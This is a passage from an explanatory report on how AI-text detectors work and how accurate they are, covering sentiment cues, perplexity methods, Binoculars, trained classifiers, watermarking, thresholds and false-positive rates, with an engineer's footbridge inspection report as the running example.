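The models were only slightly more neutral than the journalists. Even for the most neutral model, the likelihood ratio for a neutral label is 56.6 / 52.2, or about 1.08, so the label is almost no evidence that a machine wrote the text. The results more strongly support the claim that the emotions differ, since people expressed more fear and disgust and the models more joy and sadness. However, the journalists knew the whole story, while the models had only a headline. The models were also early ones without the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

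A newer study, *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro, 2026), used LIWC to compare Portuguese news articles with versions by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. In factual news, the models used emotion words about twice as often as people did (96% to 111% more). Positive words were more than twice as common in the AI versions. Anger words were 15–23% less common and sadness words 23–39% less common, though two of these six decreases across the three models were not statistically significant.

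The results also depended on the human text used for comparison. In false news stories, the models' overall increase in emotion words was smaller, at 42–67%, and they used anger words 33–51% less than human writers did. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that people who write false news use negative emotion to make a story more dramatic.

The two studies differ in language, models, prompts and measuring tools, so we can't tell which of these caused the disagreement. They may also conflict less than they seem to. The rate of emotion words could double from two to four per hundred words, and a classifier might still label the article neutral.

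*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies. Those that measured sentiment consistently found AI text more neutral than human text, but they disagreed about whether it was more positive or negative. Studies of specific emotions also disagreed about whether AI text contained more or less of them. Twenty-five of the studies used GPT-3.5, now an old model. Only nine used more than one prompt, and none of those focused on how the prompt changed the language.

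### When AI text is more emotional

Hotel reviews are the best-known case of AI text being more emotional than human text. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, compared ChatGPT's writing with people's in sets of 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines. ChatGPT's text was both more emotional and more analytical, so a formal style does not rule out emotional language. According to *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, the AI reviews had a more positive emotional tone.

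Emotional language pointed to a machine in the hotel reviews, but that doesn't hold for all reviews. In *Ensemble learning approach for distinguishing human and computer-generated Arabic reviews*, people's reviews had more words for sadness (6.4% against 1.9%), anger (3.7% against 2.7%) and joy (1.16% against 0.03%) than the computer-generated ones. The computer-generated reviews had more words for disgust (4.9% against 0.1%).

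Models can also seem warmer than people when the task calls for warmth. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes an experiment with 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Raters gave replies by three models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. By contrast, *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed positive emotions less fully than people did on social media. The results also varied by model and by whether the model was continuing a post or replying to one.

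A user can prompt a model for a particular emotion, but the result may differ from what a person would write. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) examined texts that six models wrote in English and Arabic to express named emotions. In English, human texts expressing anger, fear or sadness scored near zero, the most negative end of LIWC's tone scale. Texts by GPT-4o and DeepSeek differed markedly from the human ones, so they must have been less negative. When Alsadhan had models imitate two poets and two presidents, the imitations did not fully match the emotional density of the originals.

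Editing by a language model can add emotion too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used the NRC lexicon to count emotion words in 86 student essays about self-driving cars before and after three models revised them. In the models' general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. When the students revised their own essays, most categories changed by less than 5%.

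The same models removed many pronouns, which may help explain why AI prose can seem detached even when it contains more emotion words. In a separate experiment, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot were 69% more likely to stay neutral than those who wrote without one. A reader might mistake the missing "I" and the lack of a firm opinion for a lack of feeling.

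### How DSIPA uses sentiment

Some detectors use emotion without assuming that AI text has less of it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, start from the idea that a neutral rewrite changes the sentiment of AI text less than that of human text. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the text five times, following instructions such as "Rewrite this objectively and without emotion".
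2. A sentiment classifier gives the original and each rewrite a probability of being negative, neutral or positive.
3. The program calculates the divergence between the original's probabilities and those of each rewrite, and averages the results.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the program labels the text AI-written.

The divergence for one rewrite is

*D* = |ln(*neg* / *neg*′)| + |ln(*neu* / *neu*′)| + |ln(*pos* / *pos*′)|

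where the unmarked values belong to the original and the marked ones to the rewrite. Taking logarithms means that *D* depends on the ratio between two probabilities rather than the gap between them. Suppose a person and a model each write a letter complaining about the footbridge, and the classifier gives these invented scores:

| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's letter | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
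| Neutral rewrite | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Model's letter | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Neutral rewrite | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

For the person's letter, *D* is 1.10 + 0.92 + 0.69 = 2.71. For the model's letter, it is 0.22 + 0.13 + 0.22 = 0.57. A threshold of 1 would classify both correctly. Li and colleagues chose their threshold using a separate set of texts and kept it the same in every test.

A second version of DSIPA adds a pair of opposite changes. For example, the model expands the neutral rewrite and then shortens it, and the program compares the result with the original.

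### DSIPA's accuracy

The tests covered Reuters news, student essays, academic abstracts, Yelp reviews and code. The AI texts came from several models, including GPT-4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. The F1 scores on GPT-5.2's writing varied greatly with length.

| Kind of text | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.921 |
| Academic papers | 0.753 | 0.893 | 0.931 |
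| Student essays | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.917 |

DSIPA's detection scores for essays and code written by GPT-3.5 rose with length at first but then fell. Translating news texts into Chinese and back reduced the second version's F1 from 0.892 to 0.835. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DSIPA is less reliable on very short texts and in genres that allow little freedom of style. Inspection reports belong to such a genre, and none of the five collections contained any.

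The scores also might not hold up well elsewhere. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection*, tested a predecessor called SentiDetect, which used essentially the same two measures. On news and essays by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the better of its two versions scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Swapping individual words cut its scores by about half.

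DSIPA's 0.892 on news is much higher than this, but the later texts may have been easier to classify. Binoculars, a rival detector that appeared in both papers, also rose, from 0.58 on GPT-4's news texts in 2025 to 0.88 in the later translation test, and a better method can't explain that rise. The 2026 results are also not entirely consistent. One test gives an F1 of 0.932 for GPT-5.2's news texts cut to 200 tokens, while the table above gives 0.889 for 256 tokens.

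### Stable sentiment and absent emotion

DSIPA measures how much a text's emotion changes in a neutral rewrite, which is different from what the newspaper editor noticed. A model's furious letter would count as stable if the rewrite stayed furious, and a person's calm letter might also count as stable because it has little emotion to remove.

Formal prose causes a further difficulty because DSIPA compares ratios. Suppose the classifier scores an engineer's report as 0.04 negative, 0.94 neutral and 0.02 positive. If the rewrite gets the same scores, *D* is 0 and the program wrongly labels the report AI-written. If the rewrite gets 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, *D* is 1.42 and the program correctly labels it human. No probability changed by more than 0.03, so a small variation in the classifier's scores could decide the result.

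A separate measurement in *DSIPA* is closer to what a reader might notice. A language model scored the sentiment of each sentence, and the researchers calculated the average change from one sentence to the next:

shift rate = (|*s*₂ − *s*₁| + |*s*₃ − *s*₂| + … + |*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁|) / (*n* − 1)

Four sentences with scores of 0, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 have a shift rate of (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4, which is the average change in score from one sentence to the next. Li and colleagues compared 100 human and 100 AI texts in each of the five collections. The average shift rate was about 0.31 for human texts and 0.15 for texts by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a gap remained even in news and academic abstracts.

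This is fairly good evidence that emotion varied less in those models' writing. But averages don't show how often individual human texts fall below 0.15, and a calm inspection report might easily be one of them.

### What the cue adds for an inspection report

People have good reasons to leave emotion out of some documents. An auditor who sounded angry with a client might seem biased, and a company's lawyers might worry that readers would take regret as an admission of fault. Incident reports and legal notices follow similar conventions. The engineer could have been deeply upset by the two deaths and still have written twelve calm pages. A model would probably also write a calm inspection report, but it could write an angry letter to the council if asked.

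As an invented example, suppose that 97% of models' inspection reports express no emotion, compared with 95% of engineers' reports and 40% of human writing in general. An editor who compares an unemotional report with human writing in general would get a likelihood ratio of 97 / 40, or about 2.4, in favour of a machine. Comparing it with engineers' reports gives 97 / 95, or about 1.02. Once the editor knows the genre, the lack of emotion is almost no evidence of a machine. The genre's conventions also help to explain the even register.

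If models use as many extra positive words in inspection reports as Rodrigues and colleagues found in news, cheerful remarks about the council's swift response would be a better reason to suspect a machine than a lack of regret. A completely plain report would then be slight evidence of a human author. To find out, the editor would have to count emotion words in inspection reports by engineers and by models, excluding terms such as "stress" and "fatigue".

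## How AI-text detectors work

The newspaper editor could paste the footbridge report into an AI-text detector and get a label or a percentage within seconds. The meaning of that result depends on how the detector produced it. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) separates zero-shot methods, which use a language model's probabilities and need no labelled examples, from supervised classifiers, which learn from texts labelled as human or AI-written. Watermarking requires whoever runs the language model to put a signal into the text as the model generates it.

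### Perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Perplexity combines the probabilities that a model gives to a text's tokens into one figure:

PPL = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their probabilities. Suppose that each word of "The cable snapped without warning" is one token and that a model gives the words these invented probabilities:

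| Word | Probability (*p*) | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| cable | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| snapped | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| without | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| warning | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 12.21, an average of 2.44 per word, so the perplexity is e^2.44, or about 11.5. This is equivalent to choosing among 11.5 equally likely words at each step. If the cable "hummed" instead, with a probability of 0.0001, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the perplexity would be 39.8. One odd word can more than triple the perplexity of a short sentence, though it would hardly change the perplexity of a twelve-page report.

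AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour probable words. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model reproduces how people write collectively, whereas an individual picks words to suit a meaning and a context.

But human text can have low perplexity too. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity methods fail on human-written documents in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. The stock phrases of an inspection report might also be easy to predict, whether a person or a model wrote them.

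The examiner also seldom knows which model to use for the calculation. In the white-box setting, the detector uses the probabilities of the model that may have written the text. In the black-box setting, it has to use a substitute model, whose probabilities may be quite different.

### Variation in perplexity

Some detectors also measure how much perplexity varies within a text. Suppose the four sentences of one paragraph have perplexities of 18, 20, 22 and 20, and those of another have 5, 40, 10 and 25. Both paragraphs average 20, but their standard deviations are 1.6 and 15.8. According to Emi and Spero, the original version of GPTZero used both perplexity and this kind of variation, which it called "burstiness".

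In some stylometric papers, such as Shan, Lee and Hao's, "burstiness" instead means uneven use of words, which can be calculated without a language model. A report that mentions "corrosion" thirty times on one page and nowhere else could be bursty in that sense even if its perplexity stayed level. Researchers disagree about whether predictability fluctuates more in human or AI text, so a detector's maker has to find out from examples.

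### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures how small changes to a text affect the probability a language model assigns to it. If a model wrote "The cable snapped without warning", it probably chose likely words, so replacing "snapped" with "parted" will usually make the sentence less probable. A person might have written "parted" to begin with, so changing a person's sentence could make it more or less probable.

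DetectGPT tests this in four steps:

1. A second language model replaces random two-word stretches until it has changed about 15% of the words. It does this about 100 times, starting from the original each time.
2. The scoring model calculates the log probability of the original and of every altered version.
3. The program subtracts the altered versions' average from the original's figure and divides by their standard deviation.
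4. If the result is above a threshold, the program labels the text machine-generated.

Suppose a text has a log probability of −120, and its altered versions average −130 with a standard deviation of 4. The result is (−120 + 130) / 4 = 2.5, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. If another text scores −150 and its altered versions average −149 with the same standard deviation, the result is −0.25, which suggests a human author.

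Running a model about 100 times for each text is slow. Bao and colleagues' Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and considers each position separately. The program draws 10,000 alternative tokens from the model's predictions for that position and calculates how probable such alternatives usually are. It then works out

*d* = (ln *p*(text) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log probability that such alternatives would have on average and σ is its standard deviation. Like the z-scores in Burrows's Delta, *d* measures distance from an average in standard deviations. Bao and colleagues found that it was typically about 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text. A set of tests that took DetectGPT 22 hours took the new method four minutes.

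### Binoculars

Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which an examiner rarely has. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this "the capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysics" are a surprising combination, and the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

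Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar language models. The program takes one model's predictions for each next token and calculates how surprising they would be, on average, to the other model. This quantity, the cross-perplexity, is high when the subject would make any model's next word hard to predict. The score is a ratio:

*B* = ln(perplexity) / ln(cross-perplexity)

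Binoculars labels a text "machine" if its score, *B*, is below the standard threshold of 0.901. In the five-word example, ln(perplexity) was 2.44. If ln(cross-perplexity) were 2.9, *B* would be 0.84 and the label would be "machine". If it were 2.5, *B* would be 0.98 and the label would be "human", although the perplexity is the same. The machine-written capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars classified it correctly, while DetectGPT labelled it human and GPTZero gave it a 49.71% score for AI.

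Hans and colleagues say the score indicates whether a similar language model could have generated the text. A person might have written the same text, so Binoculars can still mistake famous documents and stock phrases for AI writing.

The accuracy of these methods also depends on the age of their scoring models. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, blame old scoring models for the poor results of freely available detectors on recent AI text. *SPADE* (2026) therefore also runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with newer model pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. It includes a newer zero-shot method too, which scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the scores.

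### Trained classifiers

Supervised classifiers depend on labelled data, a large set of texts whose origins the developers believe they know. Emi and Spero took the human texts for Pangram only from 2021 or earlier, to reduce the risk of including AI text by mistake.

Pangram's developers had language models write a "mirror" of each human text to keep the classifier from relying on topic or length. For a restaurant review, the prompt would ask for a review of the same restaurant with the same number of stars and about the same length.

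Formatting can also reveal whether a text was written by a person or an AI. Adam and colleagues show an AI text with normal formatting beside a human text from one public collection that is all lower case and has stray spaces around the punctuation.

Adding more data stops helping after a while because most examples are easy. In Emi and Spero's first experiments, improvement levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing. They then turned to hard-negative mining, which means retraining a classifier on human texts that it wrongly flagged. Human texts are the "negatives" because they lack what the detector is meant to find. The procedure is as follows:

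1. Train a classifier on an initial set of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on a much larger pool of human texts and collect the ones it labels as AI.
3. Add a sample of these to the training set, along with a new mirror of each.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat the process until it stops improving.

In the company's own tests on about four million human texts kept out of the mining, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It also fell for emails, which were not in the training data, although Emi and Spero give the new rate as 0.8% in one place and zero in another.

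Mining can correct errors only on writing that resembles something in the pool. The 2024 pool included 15 million reviews and 7 million examples from books, but had no separate category for engineers' inspection reports.

### Why a classifier's verdict is hard to explain

An examiner can split Burrows's Delta into the contributions of individual words. A neural network combines the words through many layers of calculation, and its internal numbers don't correspond to features a reader could look up.

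GPTZero's Deep Scan partly explains a result by scoring how much each sentence's presence raises or lowers the probability that the text is AI-written. In a test on 100 documents, Adam and colleagues removed the most influential sentences and the probability fell. They acknowledge that the scores are not necessarily causal. If Deep Scan highlighted the footbridge report's sentence about the corroded cable, the editor would know that the result depended on that sentence, but not which property of the sentence mattered or whether a machine had written it.

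The companies also keep parts of their methods secret. The only detailed accounts of how Pangram and GPTZero work are the companies' own papers, and GPTZero's paper leaves out the design of its network. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) had already described GPTZero as a black box. Even less is available about Originality.ai. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested all three detectors in 2026, describes it only as a supervised classifier trained on a large labelled collection.

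Epoch AI also describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. That matches the original version, but Adam and colleagues, writing for GPTZero in February 2026, describe a supervised neural classifier. They chose this design because such classifiers do better than zero-shot methods on the kinds of text they were trained on. GPTZero's own account is probably the better guide to the current product.

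### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal, and a program can look for it without judging whether the style seems human. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot.

Before Gemini chooses a token, the watermarking program combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number. Several functions use that number to give every possible next token a value of 0 or 1. The program then holds a tournament, which works like this with three functions:

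1. The model draws eight candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, possibly with repeats.
2. The program pairs them at random and keeps the token in each pair with the higher value under the first function, breaking ties at random.
3. The four winners compete under the second function and the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next token in the text.

To check a text, someone with the key recalculates the values for each token and averages them:

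score = sum of all values / (number of functions × number of tokens)

If 0 and 1 are equally likely, ordinary text should score about 0.5. In a match between two different tokens, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, which means it has a 1 three-quarters of the time. So strongly watermarked text could score up to about 0.75.

Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. Four tokens and three functions give only 12 values, and 12 coin tosses produce at least nine heads (a score of 0.75 or more) about 7% of the time. With 400 tokens there are 1,200 values, and a score that high would almost never occur by chance. Real watermarks are weaker than this example, partly because later rounds of the tournament add less evidence, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

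The watermark does not have to make the writing worse. With two tokens in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random numbers. A live experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses found no loss of quality.

However, the program can't add much of a signal where the model has almost no choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next token, which leaves less room for a watermark. The fixed phrases of an inspection report might also leave little room for one.

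Editing weakens the signal too. Each value depends on the previous four tokens, so changing one token disturbs the evidence at five positions, and replacing every fifth token could remove nearly all of the signal. *EntroBench* (2026) found that common edits by users who weren't trying to hide anything could substantially weaken watermarks.

If the editor had access to the key and found a clear SynthID watermark in the footbridge report, that would be strong evidence that Gemini generated the wording. It wouldn't show who investigated the bridge, because Gemini could have added the watermark while polishing an engineer's draft. Finding no watermark would be much weaker evidence that a person wrote the report, since the writer could have used a model that doesn't add one or edited the text heavily.

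### The PAN watermarking task

Programs can also watermark a text after someone has written it. In PAN's *Text Watermarking* (2026), entrants' programs inserted signals into political speeches, the organisers altered the speeches automatically, and the programs then tried to detect the signals. Bevendorff and colleagues explain that this approach can authenticate human as well as AI text, so such a watermark shows that somebody marked the text, not that a machine wrote it. The titles in PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026) show that at least two teams used synonym substitution, which could mean choosing between "start" and "begin" according to a secret key.

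PAN measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of watermarked texts a program detected and the share of unmarked texts it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5. The winner scored 0.824 and the organisers' baseline 0.720.

Entrants also lost points for changing the original too much. One program had a balanced accuracy of 0.819, almost equal to the winner's, but came sixth. It scored 0.071 out of 1 for keeping the original wording, compared with 0.948 for the winner. Rewriting most of a speech can apparently produce a durable watermark, but few speakers would accept such extensive changes.

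### Labels, shares and confidence scores

Detectors report their results in different forms. Adam and colleagues list what the three commercial products return to programs that use them:

| Detector | Result for the document | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | A label | Shares of the text that are AI-generated, AI-assisted and human |
| Originality.ai | A label | Confidence that the label is correct |
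| GPTZero | Human, AI or mixed | Probability of each label, and a prediction for each sentence |

Without further explanation, a score of "50% AI" could mean that a machine almost certainly wrote half of the text, or that there is an even chance that it wrote all of it. GPTZero's "mixed" label is meant to separate these cases. The chance that a machine wrote a text also depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among those being checked, so a 90% confidence score does not necessarily mean a 90% chance.

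Detectors also define their labels differently. GPTZero treats human text that a model has polished as a subtype of AI text, so if an engineer ran a whole draft through a chatbot, the result could be labeled "AI". Pangram reports polished text separately, as "AI-assisted", so the two detectors could give the same document different labels.

A detector may have to divide a long report into parts and combine their scores. If three parts have AI scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the report's overall score would be 0.1 using the median, 0.37 using the average and 0.9 using the maximum. Adam and colleagues mention all three methods but don't say which GPTZero uses.

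Labels can also hide how close a decision was. In the older version of GPTZero that *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes, 88% AI text was labelled "mix" and 89% was labelled "AI". The current version changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" predictions to "human", because false accusations can harm writers. A "human" label from GPTZero may mean that the evidence for AI was too weak to report. By contrast, PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) lets a detector return exactly 0.5 for a case it can't classify, and encourages entrants to use that score instead of guessing.

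Published error rates depend on how "mixed" labels are counted. Epoch AI tested the detector Pangram on passages written entirely by AI in imitation of particular authors, and counted "mixed" as a miss. Pangram missed 10.1% of the passages by that count, but would have missed 6.1% if "mixed" had counted as a success.

Some researchers ask a language model whether a text is human or AI-written. *CrisisFake* (2026) compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. If the model gives "AI" a probability of 0.03 and "HUMAN" 0.01, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. This score measures only how likely the model is to answer "AI" rather than "HUMAN", so finding out how often such answers are correct requires testing the model on texts whose origin is known.

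### Moving the threshold

Most detectors calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the editor runs a detector on ten reports by engineers and ten by language models, and gets these invented scores, where higher means more machine-like:

- **Engineers:** 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.56, 0.63, 0.84
- **Models:** 0.27, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.76, 0.83, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99

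The errors depend on where the editor puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Engineers' reports wrongly flagged | Models' reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer engineers but misses more machine text. No threshold avoids both errors, because the scores of human and machine text overlap. Only a better detector could reduce the overlap. Binoculars gives machine text low scores, so lowering its threshold has the same effect as raising the threshold on other detectors.

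A school that might punish a student has reason to choose a high threshold, while a website that only sends suspicious reviews to a human moderator could choose a lower one. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and measure how much AI text each catches. Emi and Spero used a rate of 1%, and Hans and colleagues used 0.01%.

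Setting a threshold for such a low false-positive rate takes many human-written texts. At 0.01%, we would expect only one false positive in 10,000 texts. If the editor had only 20 engineers' reports, one wrongly flagged report would be 5% of them, so the editor couldn't tell a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% from one with a rate of 0.01%.

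## How accurate detectors are and whose writing they wrongly flag

A newspaper with no labelled inspection reports has to rely on error rates that others have measured. Published false-positive rates range from almost zero to over 60%, mainly because researchers have tested different detectors on different people's writing. Detection is easiest when nobody has tried to disguise the text.

### Four detectors on six kinds of text

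In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector based on RoBERTa, a small language model. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write passages matching them in subject and length. The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Kind of text | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
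|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel extracts | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| News | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 51.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 30.6% |

The three commercial detectors rarely flagged human text as AI-written, and they did so most often on short reviews. They also missed little AI text. All three had their highest miss rates on restaurant reviews written by Gemini, of which Pangram missed 2%, Originality.ai 4.5% and GPTZero 7%.

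The RoBERTa detector did far worse. It missed up to 51% of AI passages, depending on the genre, and it usually gave human-written news articles higher AI scores than AI-written ones. But OpenAI built it in 2020 to recognise the output of GPT-2, a much older model, so its poor performance is weak evidence about newer free detectors.

The commercial results probably make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are. About half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and some of these have no full stops. A detector could distinguish such text from a chatbot's without being good at identifying whether a person or a chatbot wrote a piece of modern prose.

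Jabarian and Imas also set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, choosing the one that best separated human from AI writing in the texts they were testing. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. An editor couldn't find such thresholds without labelled texts, and would probably use one threshold for everything. With a threshold of 0.5 throughout, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3–2.9%. Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

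### Fewer than 50 words

Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of under 50 words, about 160 written by humans and about 160 by each model. They left out Originality.ai because it returned an error for some of these passages. Pangram's false-positive rate was at most 2.5% in any genre and GPTZero's was at most 3.3%, while RoBERTa's ranged from 29% to 49%.

Short AI texts were harder to catch. GPTZero missed up to 20% of a model's reviews or blog posts, and Pangram up to 7%. Both did worst on news, where GPTZero missed 44% of Claude Opus 4's passages and Pangram 22%. The news percentages are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests there were only nine news passages, so they are very uncertain.

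Some of the short AI texts may also have been too easy to identify. In one that Jabarian and Imas reprint, Claude Sonnet 4 politely refuses to write wordplay that might hurt people with dwarfism. Any reader would recognise that refusal as a chatbot's work.

### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Each detector has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.5 on one is not equivalent to 0.5 on another. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compared detectors at equal false-positive rates. They chose a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate a school or publisher would tolerate, and adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it.

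The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that each detector missed.

| Policy cap | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 51.3% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 23.0% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 96.8% |

GPTZero's sudden drop from 100% to 2.9% results from how it scores texts. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it must have given the human texts it wrongly flagged scores above 0.9, like those of AI texts. The only way to get below 0.71% was to flag nothing. On this model's writing, GPTZero would therefore be better than Originality.ai for a school that tolerated wrongly flagging 1% of human texts, but useless if the limit were 0.5%.

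A sample of 1,992 texts is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%, because one wrongly flagged text is already 0.05% of the sample. Pangram's actual rate under that cap was 0.05%, or one text.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

Writing from before ChatGPT is a good test of false positives, because almost every flag a detector raises on it must be a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each contained five essays of 250–500 words. ChatGPT was released one day before the 2022 deadline, so hardly any applicants from 2020 to 2022 can have used it.

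| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised the error rate for essays by about ten times. The rates for applicants are higher still because each applicant had five chances to be flagged. If the errors on different essays were independent, a rate of 2.8% per essay would give

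1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵ = 13.2%

of applicants at least one false flag. The actual figure was 11.9%. The same thing would happen to an editor who checked the footbridge report in five parts and treated one flagged part as proof.

Stray text and formatting also affected the results. Isley and colleagues extracted the essays from application files, and some still contained headings, formatting marks or the essay question. Removing these changed the labels of 1,015 essays, including 865 that had been labeled "AI". An investigator should therefore give a detector only the prose the writer is supposed to have written.

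### Web pages and site templates

A detector's error rate can be much higher on other text than on benchmark text. To estimate how much of the web is AI-generated, Visokay and colleagues used the free version of EditLens, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

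The false positives clustered by website. Visokay and colleagues think the detector was reacting to site templates rather than to the writing. If so, a detector's errors are not independent, and fifty flagged pages from one council's website might all be false positives caused by the same template.

The commercial Pangram 4 did far better. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 of the old pages. The free detector had flagged 1,593 of these, while Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593. Both detectors come from the same company, so an error rate for one "Pangram" detector can be badly wrong for another.

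The free EditLens detector and Binoculars, which are different kinds of detector, made largely unrelated mistakes on human text. Among 1.77 million old pages in English, including bilingual ones, both flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. A false flag from one therefore made a false flag from the other no more likely, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

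### A test with ten articles

Even a very small test can expose a bad detector. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested five detectors on ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier.

| Tool | Share of text flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% for all ten |
| Originality.ai | 0% for eight, 1% for two |
| Grammarly | 0% for eight, 7% and 9% for the others |
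| ZeroGPT | 5–76% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71–100% |

ZeroGPT rated four of the articles more than 50% AI, including an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai flagged most of the text in every article. These results are unacceptable, even from a small sample.

Ten articles are too few to show that a detector is good, though. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human texts would still get ten out of ten right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, mentions a more encouraging study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, but the same reasoning applies. A detector with a false-positive rate of 2% would do that well about 4% of the time, so the true rate for similar assignments is probably below 2% but not necessarily zero.

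### Writers in a second language

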